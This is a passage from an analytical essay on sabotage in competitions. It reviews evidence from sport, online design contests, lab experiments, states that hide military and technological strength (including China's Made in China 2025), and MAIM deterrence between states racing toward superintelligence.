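Sport is a useful place to study sabotage because the prizes are real and referees record offences. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) studied 1,422 fights at judo world championships. They counted it as sabotage when a fighter stopped an opponent's attack in an unsportsmanlike way. After a 2009 rule change let fighters do this once without penalty, it became much more common. Less qualified fighters were more likely to commit sabotage, and more qualified fighters were more likely to be the victims.

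The rule change helps to rule out clumsiness as the explanation, because a fighter who breaks the rules by accident would do so just as often when the penalty does no harm. It also reduces the problem of officials recording only the sabotage they notice. If referees miss a third of all offences both before and after the change, the recorded number still rises by the same percentage as the true number. The comparison would mislead only if referees became quicker to penalise an offence once the penalty did no harm, which is quite possible.

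The rule change is weaker evidence of why the weaker fighter is usually the saboteur. Both before and after 2009, a fighter facing a better opponent probably had to fend off more attacks, and so had more chances to stop one unfairly. Showing that weaker fighters sabotage more readily would require comparing offences per attack faced, or showing that the rule change affected weaker fighters more than stronger ones.

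In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) used football to test the idea that underdogs turn to sabotage because productive effort gains them less. An earlier conference version by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, used data on 765 matches in the top German league between 2005 and 2008. They identified the favourite from betting odds, and measured sabotage by each team's share of the fouls and productive effort by its successful tackles. Underdogs relied more on fouls and favourites more on tackles.

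This fits the theory, but it could also happen without any sabotage. Less skilled defenders mistime more tackles, so weaker teams foul more by accident. Successful tackles may likewise reflect skill rather than effort. Teams also foul mostly when the other side has the ball, and better teams tend to have it longer. In a hypothetical match, the favourite has the ball for 36 minutes and the underdog for 24, and each team fouls once in every three minutes of the opponent's possession. The underdog then commits 12 fouls and the favourite 8, so the underdog's share is 60 per cent although neither team is rougher. Prinz and colleagues allow for attendance and the characteristics of the referee, among other things, but those controls would not remove this effect. Fouls per minute of the opponent's possession would be a fairer measure.

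Some fouls are deliberate. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied a change in incentives that was meant to encourage attacking football. Harbring and colleagues explain that the Spanish league began awarding three points for a win instead of two. The study compared league matches with the same teams' matches in a competition where the incentives had not changed. Teams attacked more in the league, but they also engaged in much more destructive play, and the number of goals stayed the same.

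Players do not become clumsier when a win is worth more, so at least some destructive play must be deliberate. According to Harbring and colleagues, the measures of destructive play included the number of defenders as well as red and yellow cards, and fielding an extra defender is legal. The comparison does not show whether the stronger team suffers more, since a bigger reward for winning gives both sides a reason to play destructively.

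Foul counts can also mislead if referees detect some players' offences more often than others'. A skilled player may be better at fouling unseen, and a referee may expect the weaker side to foul and watch it more closely. In either case the weaker side would look like the main saboteur even if both sides fouled equally. A simple comparison of favourites and underdogs has this problem, but comparing the same teams under different incentives avoids it as long as referees watch them the same way throughout.

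### What happens when the organiser evens up the contest

In many horse races, the better horses have to carry more weight to give the weaker ones a chance. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, found more interference between horses in British races with such handicaps.

This fits the earlier calculations for a two-person Tullock contest, where effort and the gain from sabotage are both greatest when the contestants are evenly matched. A handicap that makes them try harder also makes sabotage more rewarding, so an organiser who wants more effort without more sabotage has to make sabotage harder or punish it more severely.

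A firm that gives weaker candidates for promotion a head start can also encourage sabotage. A colleague who is sure to lose may not bother to sabotage anybody, but a head start gives that colleague a realistic chance. When all the candidates have a realistic chance, each has something to gain from obstructing a rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler list this as one reason an organiser might hesitate to use affirmative action. The policy may still be worthwhile, because the extra effort or the fairer chances may outweigh the damage.

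Handicapping strong contestants could make them either less or more likely to be sabotaged. A handicap removes part of their advantage, and with it part of the reason to single them out. But a favourite with a comfortable lead may have been fairly safe, and now faces rivals who can gain from a small amount of damage. Prinz and colleagues found something similar in football, where matches between unequal teams were less intense than matches between equal ones.

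Interference in a race can be accidental, however. Horses of similar speed run closer together and are more likely to bump or block one another, whatever their jockeys intend, and a handicap is designed to produce close finishes. More interference in handicap races is weaker evidence of sabotage than the rise in judo offences after the rule change, because the handicap changes how easily accidents happen as well as what a jockey gains from sabotage.

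### When designers rate their rivals

The largest data set comes from Threadless, a company that runs weekly T-shirt design contests online. Its members rate the designs from 0 to 5 stars, and the company usually picks the winners from those with the highest ratings. Members can rate other designs in a week when they have entered their own, so they can hurt a rival's chances by giving a low rating. Other members never learn who gave which rating.

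Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed about 38 million ratings that 74,525 designers gave to 154,086 entries in 511 contests. They measured sabotage by how much more often designers gave zero stars when they were competing. Because a zero can also be an honest opinion, they compared each designer's ratings in weeks when they had entered with those in weeks when they hadn't, to account for people who are always harsh. They also compared competitors' and outsiders' ratings of the same design, to account for designs that deserve a zero.

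Riedl and colleagues found no sabotage on average. Competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give zero stars. But this difference depended on skill, which they measured by the average rating of a designer's earlier entries. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how many percentage points competing adds to the chance that a designer gives a rival zero stars. "Weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

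| | Weak rival | Average rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak designer | −1.9 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Average designer | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Strong designer | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

Competitors marked strong entrants down more, and strong designers did so most. Riedl and colleagues put the increase at up to 6 points at the top of the scale, but that estimate is less certain because very few designers averaged 3.5 stars or more. Past winners were especially likely to sabotage, and their victims were mostly other past winners. This is consistent with the idea that strength attracts sabotage only when rivals can see it. Threadless published no ranking of designers, but it made its winners well known through interviews and T-shirts that carried their names.

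Part of the pattern could arise without sabotage. Suppose competitors are kind and give every design a tenth fewer zeros than outsiders do. If outsiders would give a weak design a zero 20 per cent of the time, competitors would do so 18 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 percentage points. For a strong design that outsiders would give a zero 5 per cent of the time, the gap would be only half a point. Kindness would therefore seem to fade as the rival's skill rises. But kindness could not produce extra zeros, so the positive figures for strong rivals do suggest that some competitors marked them down on purpose. That conclusion depends on the effect of skill being linear.

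Counting only zeros also misses milder sabotage, such as giving two stars to a rival's design that deserves four. Because very good designs rarely deserve low marks, a two-star rating may be a more believable way to harm them than a zero. If so, the study underestimates how much the strongest entrants are sabotaged.

Threadless doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning in 2005, and Riedl and colleagues used the change to test whether competitors gave low ratings for their own gain. Before the change, competitors were 3.7 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give a design a zero. Over the next six months, that gap shrank by 2.2 points to 1.5. Poorer work is hard to blame for the extra zeros, because outsiders thought the designs had improved. The bigger prize therefore made the average competitor less generous, though still less likely than an outsider to give a zero.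 The test shows that money affected competitors' ratings, but it doesn't show that they targeted the strongest entrants in particular.

Competitors may target strong rivals because a zero rating does them more harm, because they are more likely to win, or both. A zero takes four stars from a design that deserves four but only one from a design that deserves one, so the same act does more damage to an abler victim, as in Ishida's model. Long-standing feuds do not fully explain the targeting, since Riedl and colleagues found that the same designer rated the same rival differently depending on whether the two were competing for a prize.

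An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (2019), also reports more sabotage in larger contests. This is unexpected, because the average contest had 407 entries and everyone except the victim shares the benefit of a zero. Giving a zero takes only a click, so even a tiny gain may be enough to motivate it. But prizes grew along with contests over the years, and bigger prizes may explain some of the increase.

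Competitors' ratings could affect which design wins. When Riedl and colleagues left them all out, the top-ranked design changed in 12 per cent of contests, and in 25 per cent of the closest ones. They treat these figures as upper limits because leaving out all the ratings removes honest ones as well as dishonest ones, along with the ratings designers gave themselves.

The studies agree less about who the saboteurs are. In judo and German football they are mostly the weaker contestants, while on Threadless they are mostly the stronger ones. Riedl and colleagues suggest that good designers are also better at recognising good designs, and so at finding the rivals worth marking down. The number of contestants also matters. A judo fight has only two, so if the stronger one is sabotaged, the weaker one must be the saboteur. In a contest with hundreds of entries, a strong designer's most dangerous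 rivals are other strong designers, so the same designer can be both saboteur and victim.

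## Do contestants who expect sabotage hold back in practice?

When the threat of sabotage lowers output, the cause may be that saboteurs destroyed some of it or that contestants held back. Experimenters can tell the two apart by measuring output before any damage takes effect. They can also vary how much contestants see of one another's progress, to test whether people work harder when rivals can't see who is ahead.

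### What happens when nobody can see who leads

In Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, contestants may avoid early work because a small lead would make them a target. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) studied a way to prevent this. If the organiser keeps the standings secret until the end, rivals can't tell whom to attack, so contestants are no longer penalised for leading.

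In the earlier two-round example, with a prize of 90 and a cost of 3 per act of sabotage, working alone in round one cut a contestant's expected payoff from 27 to 0. If nobody sees any positions until the end, her two rivals believe that all three are level, so each picks a victim at random. The contestant who secretly worked attacks one of them in round two. She loses if both rivals attack her, which happens a quarter of the time. She ties for first place in another quarter of cases and wins in the remaining half, so her chance of winning is 62.5 per cent. After paying for her own sabotage, she can expect about 53, nearly twice the 27 she would get by doing nothing in round one.

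But hiding positions doesn't necessarily give the organiser more finished work, because it also makes early sabotage worthwhile. In one equilibrium with hidden positions, all three contestants work in both rounds, and each sabotages one rival in round one and the other in round two. Together they produce six steps and destroy six. With visible positions they may produce three and destroy three, so nothing is left either way. If sabotage were possible only in round two, contestants with hidden positions would produce six steps and destroy three. These results follow from the rules of the 2009 game and are not from the 2013 paper.

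Gürtler and colleagues tested their argument in laboratory contests between three people. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, and that the prospect of later sabotage weakened the incentive to work early on. Hiding the interim results raised productive effort. The survey shares an author with the experiment, so it isn't an independent check.

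When the standings are hidden, contestants can still sabotage each other but can't tell who is leading. A rise in effort when standings are hidden is therefore better evidence of a penalty for leading than a difference in effort between contests with and without sabotage. Visible standings can also lower effort because a leader may relax and a contestant far behind may give up. But these reactions come after contestants see the standings, so they can't easily explain low effort before then.

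### When colleagues count the output

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured withheld effort more directly. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and putting the letters in. The students in each group then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each person between 0 and 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate everything.

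Under a piece rate, participants earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the best producer received an extra $25, and only the experimenter's assessment counted. In the tournament with sabotage, pay and the bonus depended on the average assessment by the experimenter and the seven colleagues, so participants could improve their chances of winning the bonus by marking the others down. The table shows averages per person.

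| | Piece rate | Tournament | Tournament with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.65 | 14.78 | 12.30 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.12 | 12.29 | 9.63 |
| Adjusted output according to colleagues | 11.74 | 11.34 | 7.60 |

Nobody in this experiment could destroy an envelope, and the false reports came only after everyone had stopped working, so the fall from 14.78 envelopes to 12.30, about 17 per cent, was entirely due to participants withholding effort. Quality also fell, so quality-adjusted output dropped by 22 per cent. The colleagues' reports then lowered each person's score by another two envelopes without changing actual output. Participants produced less than under the piece rate, even though they could win an extra $25. Carpenter and colleagues concluded in their 2010 paper that tournaments raise effort only in the absence of office politics.

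Participants seem to have produced less in the tournament with sabotage because many expected colleagues to misreport their output. Only 60 per cent said they had expected correct reports, compared with almost everyone in the other groups. People who expected honest reports produced about 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than people who didn't. Once Carpenter and colleagues allowed for these expectations, output in the tournament with sabotage was no lower than under the piece rate.

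This result depends on few people, though. Judging by the percentages, only about 18 of the 160 expected false reports, about 16 of them in the tournament with sabotage. The participants also answered the question at the end of the session, so those who had worked slowly or had just marked down seven colleagues may have been more willing to say they had expected false reports from others.

Participants typically reported a colleague's lead of four envelopes as three, so false reports hurt productive people most. This gave fast workers a particular reason to slow down, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because each person worked only once and there is no earlier record of who was fast. Lower pay per envelope also gave everyone a reason to do less. If the experimenter's ratings matched the letter carrier's, a full-quality envelope earned about 82 cents on average instead of a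 dollar.

### When only rank is at stake

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) found that people also withhold effort when winning earns them nothing. In their experiment, 585 students in Rennes and Lyon spent ten periods decoding numbers into letters for a flat wage of one euro per period. They could work for up to two minutes each time, or stop and read a magazine. They worked in groups of three that changed every period.

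In one version, participants saw only their own output. In another, they saw the output of all three members at the end of the period. A third version also let them pay 5 cents at that point to add a unit to their own score, and a fourth let them pay 5 cents to take a unit off a rival's score instead.

| | Output from work | Final output | Share who did no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | 23.15 | 7.8% |
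| Ranking | 28.84 | 28.84 | 0.6% |
| Ranking, can add to own score | 28.14 | 28.99 | 6.2% |
| Ranking, can sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 | 8.2% |

Compared with ranking alone, the possibility of sabotage lowered final output by 3.75 units per person per period. Saboteurs destroyed 0.42 of those units. The other 3.33, almost nine tenths, were lost because people did less work, even though only about 7 per cent of participants sabotaged anybody in any one period.

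Fear of sabotage explains only part of the drop in effort. If the 8.2 per cent who did no work produced nothing, everyone else averaged 27.8 units, compared with 29.0 under ranking alone, so people who refused to work account for about two thirds of the drop. Almost as many did nothing in the version where participants could only add to their own score and had no sabotage to fear. Charness and colleagues suggest that some people would not work in such an unethical environment. But average output from work was 28.14 units in that version, against 25.51 where sabotage was possible. The threat of sabotage therefore seems to lower effort more than distaste for cheating does, although the difference in output between the two versions falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

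Participants also worked less in the period after someone had sabotaged them. Some of the holding back is therefore a response to past sabotage, though it may also reflect an expectation of more.

In a further version, participants saw each rival's output only to within two units. In a given period, 17.5 per cent of them sabotaged someone, against 13.75 per cent in the matching version with exact figures, and the amount of sabotage did not differ significantly. This does not contradict the benefit that Gürtler and colleagues found from hiding the standings, because an error of two units will often leave the ranking clear when people produce around 25. An organiser who wants to protect the leader may have to hide much more.

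### Contests between professionals

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Impact of Intermediate Information on Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher and Schneemann, 2017) examines how interim standings affect sabotage between unequal contestants. But the amount of sabotage may not show whether its likely victims work less.

*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017) studied professional teams that competed in two stages under unequal starting conditions, and found no support for three predictions from existing theory. The theory suggests that a team that wins the first stage may gain an advantage in the second, because it then has a larger prize to play for. It also suggests that the leading team may sabotage its opponent to protect its lead, and that the team behind takes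 bigger risks because it has little left to lose.

That is a reason to doubt that professionals behave as the models predict, but it is weak evidence against contestants holding back for fear of sabotage. Here the leader is the expected saboteur, and all three predictions concern what teams do once one of them is ahead. Contestants who want to avoid taking the lead have to ease off before then. In the two-round game, they do so only if there are at least three contestants, so a contest between two sides is a poor test of whether they hold back.

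### Do the strongest cut back most?

A fall in average output doesn't show which contestants cut back. Suppose two able contestants produce 20 units each and two weaker ones produce 10 each, and the threat of sabotage lowers the average from 15 to 12. The able pair may have dropped to 14 each because they expected to be the targets. But the average would also be 12 if the weaker pair had dropped to 4 each, or if everyone had produced 3 fewer units.

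The little evidence on who holds back doesn't suggest that it is the able. In the fixed pairs that Vandegrift and Yavas studied, the less able participants did badly. In the French experiment, people who sabotaged at least once had an average final output of 27.9 units, compared with 21.3 for those who never did. The high producers there seem to have sabotaged their rivals rather than held back. But an able person who refused to work would count as a low producer, so output is a poor measure of ability once people hold back.

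A better test would measure each person's ability in private, then have the same people compete with and without sabotage, and with standings visible or hidden. If strong contestants hold back because they fear becoming targets, the threat of sabotage should reduce their effort more than it reduces weaker contestants' effort when standings are visible, and this difference should shrink when standings are hidden. None of these studies reports that comparison. The experiment by Gürtler and colleagues comes closest, because it links the loss of early effort to visible leads, but a contestant can lead through luck as well as ability.

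There is even less evidence that strong contestants hide their ability. In the 2013 experiment, the organiser hid the results, so contestants did not have to choose secrecy themselves. The French students could see how often the other two had come first or last in earlier periods, and they sabotaged less when the others had often come last. A poor record therefore gave some protection, so students had some reason to slack early and pass for weak, as able employees may do in Ishida's model. Charness and colleagues did not test whether able participants did this on purpose.

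## Do states hide technological strength to avoid attack or obstruction?

Experiments offer little evidence that strong contestants hide their ability, but political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may launch a preventive attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This threat gives the rising state a reason to slow or hide its rise. An attack meant to destroy a weapons plant or a research programme is also a form of sabotage.

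### When a rising state should expect an attack

A rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. A rival therefore has to compare what it would get by attacking now with what it would get once the state has risen.

In an invented example, two states share something worth 100, and one of them can start a weapons programme at a cost of 10. Completing the programme would raise its share from 50 to 70. The other state could stop the programme with a strike, but the fighting would destroy 30 of the 100.

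| What happens | Rising state gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, no strike | 50 | 50 |
| Programme, no strike | 60 | 30 |
| No programme, strike | 30 | 40 |
| Programme, strike | 20 | 40 |

If the rival can see whether the rising state has a weapons programme, it will strike if there is one, because striking leaves it with 40 rather than 30. The rising state would then end up with 20, so it forgoes the programme and keeps 50. Nobody fights, but the rising state is holding back, since it would have built the weapons if the rival couldn't strike.

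*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. Earlier theories blamed preventive wars on large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such shifts come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters it and there is peace. When investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and confront its rivals with the completed buildup, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence that a buildup is under way.

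The example shows why secrecy is dangerous. If the rival cannot see whether there is a programme, the rising state gains by starting one whenever it expects no strike, and the rival gains by striking whenever it expects a programme. In equilibrium, the rising state starts a programme half the time and the rival strikes half the time. Both can then expect 40 instead of 50, so the rising state would be better off if it could not hide anything. Half of all strikes hit a state that has no programme, and that share would rise to four fifths if better weapons left the attacker with 46 instead of 40.

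But the rival can keep the peace even with imperfect information. If it strikes only when it detects a programme, starting one isn't worthwhile for the rising state as long as the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent.

Theorists disagree about how often such situations lead to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models that ignore this uncertainty.

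### Feigning weakness and showing strength

A strong state can also hide its strength to fight better. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) models a strong state in a crisis. The state gets a better deal in negotiations if the opponent knows its strength. But if war breaks out, it benefits from surprise, which requires an opponent who thinks it is weak. In the model, a strong state may therefore pretend to be weak while it is still negotiating.

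Suppose a concession by the opponent is worth 60 to the strong state, a war against a prepared opponent 30, and a war against a surprised one 45. If hiding its strength would certainly lead to war, the state should show it only when the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to concede.

Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War. In 1950 the United States was considering whether to push on and unify Korea by force. It consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions, read the Chinese press and watched behaviour in Beijing, and concluded that China would stay out. In late November it estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, but China actually had over 300,000 experienced troops there.

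The case shows that a state can hide a very large force from an adversary that is actively looking for it. It is weaker evidence that states hide strength to avoid attack, because China was preparing to fight. Concealment may have made the war larger, since American leaders might have stopped earlier if they had known about the 300,000 troops.

*Conceal or Reveal*, by Green and Long, examines how states choose between hiding and revealing military capabilities during long peacetime rivalries. A navy that can secretly track enemy submarines, for example, would lose some of that advantage if the enemy found out and built quieter ones. But an enemy that doesn't know about the tracking will be no more cautious because of it. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. A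 state with a substitute loses less if the adversary does counter the revealed capability.

Revealing strength can also make an adversary waste money. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States did this to the Soviet Union late in the Cold War by revealing the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union then had reason to doubt its existing defences and spend on new ones.

These arguments fit finished weapons better than unfinished programmes. A working bomber can deter an attack, but one that is still five years from completion only gives rivals a reason to attack before it is ready. A rising state may therefore do best to keep a programme secret until the weapon works and then announce it, much as a contestant in Gürtler and Münster's two-round game would like to hide a small lead and reveal a large one.

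### China's quieter language in 2018

China's handling of its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" is a well-documented case of a state talking less about its technological rise after a rival objected. The obstruction consisted of tariffs and restrictions on investment and trade, not military attack. Beijing launched the plan in May 2015 to make the country a leader in ten sectors, including robotics, aviation and electric vehicles. An accompanying technical roadmap contained over 250 targets, according to *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025).

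At first, the Chinese government promoted its Made in China 2025 plan heavily. Eliot Chen, in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, counted more than 1,400 articles mentioning it in the official outlets Xinhua and People's Daily from 2015 to 2017. Five major American news outlets published 17 between 2014 and 2017. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative published a report on Chinese trade practices that referred to the plan 116 times. The United States announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in April, and talks in early May ended without a deal.

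Eliot Chen dates the end of regular official coverage of Made in China 2025 to 17 May 2018. About 40 articles appeared over the following year. A leaked directive from June repeated an earlier order to the media not to mention the plan. According to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (2018), three state media journalists said they had been told not to use the name, while two others said they had not. A senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Chinese officials were calling the most controversial parts mere proposals by academics. He expected the officials to continue the work and change only how they talked about it.

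Chinese officials had already played down the technical roadmap in 2016. When foreign business groups complained about it, officials replied that it was "just a think tank exercise", an analyst recalls in WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*. Blaugher and colleagues note that the government calls the roadmap non-binding, but that a vice premier endorsed it publicly and most observers consider it semi-official.

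In December 2018 the central government also dropped the name "Made in China 2025" from its guidance to local authorities. The 2016 guidance had promised priority support to local governments that promoted the plan. The new version still had a passage on local governments that had successfully promoted stable industrial growth, according to The Daily Star's *Beijing eases back on 'Made in China 2025' amid trade talks*.

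### Did the programme slow down?

Most of the evidence indicates that China didn't abandon Made in China 2025. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) finds that the policy continued under other labels, such as "high-quality growth" and "dual circulation". Tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022, nearly tripling. But these benefits weren't limited to the plan's ten sectors, so they show growing support for technology in general more clearly than they show that the plan continued.

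The roadmap is more direct evidence. Blaugher and colleagues report that updated versions appeared in 2019 and 2023, after the official silence began, with revised targets for all ten sectors. In 2024 the government's main fund for the chip industry raised another $47.5 billion. In the preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce describes Beijing as "doubling down", but the Chamber isn't a neutral judge because it represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones.

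Provinces also kept using the name. Byers, in *Chinese Provinces Still Quietly Implementing Made in China 2025*, cites a count by business groups in which 12 per cent of provincial policies for carrying out the plan came after May 2018. The count shows that work continued, but it is weak evidence of the pace, because provinces would normally issue most of their policies in a plan's first years.

China reached most of its main targets in only about half of the sectors. In 2020 it produced 16.6 per cent of the semiconductors it needed, against a target of 50 per cent. Blaugher and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to strong foreign incumbents, high barriers to entry and, for chips, unrealistic targets, so the missed targets are weak evidence that China was holding back. They add that American and allied export controls, which began in October 2022, probably caused further delay.

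Made in China 2025 may also have been less effective than its critics feared. VoxEU's *The actual effect of China’s “Made in China 2025” initiative* summarises a study of Chinese listed companies. Those in the targeted sectors seemed to receive more innovation subsidies and spent more of their income on research, but there was little evidence that they became more productive or profitable, or patented more. Foreign governments may therefore have been reacting more to China's announced ambitions than to its actual strength.

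None of this proves that American pressure had no effect on China's effort, because we can't know how much China would have invested if nobody had objected. The pressure may even have raised investment, since a country that expects others to cut off its supplies has more reason to make its own. On 28 May 2018, shortly after coverage of the plan stopped, President Xi Jinping said that China could not get core technology by demanding, buying or begging for it.

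### Why did Beijing stop talking about the plan?

Eliot Chen thinks the silence was probably a direct response to the trade conflict, and calls it a "concession in perception". The timing supports him, as does the reappearance of references in official media in May 2019, after another round of talks collapsed. Five of the 40 or so remaining articles concerned relations with Europe, where Beijing apparently considered the plan less sensitive. Chen admits that a single case can't establish the cause.

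The silence may also have been part of a bargain. The week it began, President Trump announced relief for ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that American sanctions had cut off from its suppliers. Beijing had asked for the relief two weeks earlier. If it stopped using the plan's name in return, it was making a trade rather than hiding its strength. But Washington's main demand was an end to the subsidies, and silence about the plan didn't seem to be a major demand.

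The silence had domestic reasons too. In June 2018 the nationalist newspaper Global Times warned that China had become overconfident about its technology. In March 2019 the former finance minister Lou Jiwei called the plan a waste of taxpayers' money, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. Lou spoke ten months after the coverage stopped, so his criticism can't have caused the silence, though others may have shared his doubts earlier.

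The December guidance may have been partly routine. According to Caixin Global's *‘Made in China 2025’ Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities* (2018), the government removed two other priorities at the same time, cutting steel and coal capacity and promoting public-private partnerships. Neither was central to the dispute over high technology. But this doesn't explain the order to journalists seven months earlier.

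Whatever the motive, Beijing's silence could hide very little, because foreign governments already had the plan and its targets. Silence could make China seem less provocative, but it didn't prevent the tariffs that took effect on 6 July 2018. The case is therefore good evidence that a rising state under pressure will play down its ambitions while it continues to work on them, but much weaker evidence that doing so protects the state.

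### The threat of sabotage against a leader in AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of preventive attack to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power strikes first for fear of retaliation.

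The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, for instance with cyberattacks, and the threat of such attacks alone might deter it.

MAIM differs from its nuclear model in that sabotage has to reach the right target and stop the project before it succeeds. Nuclear retaliation punishes a state after it has attacked, and it works even if it can't undo the attack.

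Unlike the Korean and "Made in China 2025" cases, which show what states have done, MAIM is partly a prediction about how states would behave and partly a proposal for how they should manage the danger. If the prediction is right, a state that leads in AI faces the same choices as other strong contestants who expect sabotage.

MAIM is supposed to produce restraint. A leader that stays clear of dominance gives its rivals no reason to attack, just as the rising state in the first example keeps its 50 by not starting a programme. But restraint protects the leader only if rivals can see it, because they can't distinguish a state that has stopped in secret from one that is carrying on in secret.

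A leader that doesn't want to stop can try to hide its project. Suppose the project needs 24 more months to get beyond its rivals' reach, and each month brings a 5 per cent chance of sabotage that ends it. Its chance of success is 29 per cent. If secrecy cut the monthly risk to 1 per cent but stretched the work to 30 months, the chance would be 74 per cent. The second figure assumes that rivals don't attack on suspicion, which they may well do if they know that such projects can be hidden.

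Rushing shortens the period of danger. If the project took 12 months at the same monthly risk, it would have a 54 per cent chance of success. But a crash programme needs more chips, electricity and staff at once, and rivals may notice. If the monthly risk rose to about 10 per cent, the project would be no more likely to succeed than at the original pace. Rivals who foresee a rush also have a reason to attack earlier.

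The leader can also disperse its work. If it splits its computing power equally among four sites, an attack that destroys one leaves three quarters intact. But dispersal probably slows coordination, and each additional site gives spies another place to look. Dispersal also makes limited sabotage less useful, so rivals may give up or plan a larger attack.

### Can rivals see enough?

The argument for MAIM depends on rivals noticing a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can do so reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that another country's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this difficulty as one of the main limits of the nuclear analogy. It disputes the common assumption that great powers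 will know how fast their competitors are advancing and will recognise the critical threshold before anyone crosses it.

China's chip industry gives the doubters some support. Despite the export controls, the state-owned manufacturer SMIC used older equipment to make an advanced chip for Huawei. Blaugher and colleagues report that the speed and relative success of the effort surprised many industry experts. If experts can misjudge a field that governments and companies watch so closely, they may misjudge AI as well. But their surprise doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, since they may simply have underestimated what the older equipment could do.

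An AI project's data centres are easier to see than its training methods. A large data centre takes up land, uses a great deal of electricity and needs a supply of chips, whereas a better training method can be stored on a few computers and known to only a few people. Rivals who watch only the buildings could therefore miss a sudden advance, or mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for dominance.

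Higher stakes make secret programmes more tempting and mistaken attacks more likely. In the first example, a 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter the programme. If success instead gave the rising state everything and left the rival with nothing, with the other figures unchanged, the programme would be worth 90 after its cost, and deterring it would require at least a 57 per cent chance of detection. The rival would also need less evidence to strike. It would gain by striking if it thought a programme was more than 20 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent in the first example.

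The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes a broader criticism in *Refining MAIM*. It accepts that states won't tolerate unrestricted AI development by their rivals. But it considers MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival from making further progress. It also expects each side's calculations to be volatile because the stakes and the uncertainty are so great. The monthly figures above illustrate the doubt about sabotage, since a threat to sabotage deters a leader only if the sabotage would probably work.

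Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could make the outcome safer. This fairly answers the view that states could simply choose not to make such threats. But states can want to stop a rival without knowing when to act, and poor information then makes the threat more dangerous without making it a better deterrent.

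Better information would help, but it is hard to get from a state that fears sabotage. Boullenois and colleagues already find it increasingly difficult to assess China's technological capabilities, and attribute the growing secrecy to concerns about national security. A leading state that wanted to prove its restraint would have to let rivals or inspectors examine its projects, but a potential saboteur could learn from the same inspections where the data centres are and how the state protects them.

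## Do leading AI companies have reason to play down their progress?

The law protects a leading AI company from its rivals better than it protects a leading state. A competitor that wrecked the company's data centre would face prosecution, so rivals are more likely to use means that are legal or hard to trace. Most of those means also have ordinary business uses, and count as sabotage only if a rival uses them to damage the leader for its own gain.

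### What rivals can do to a leading company

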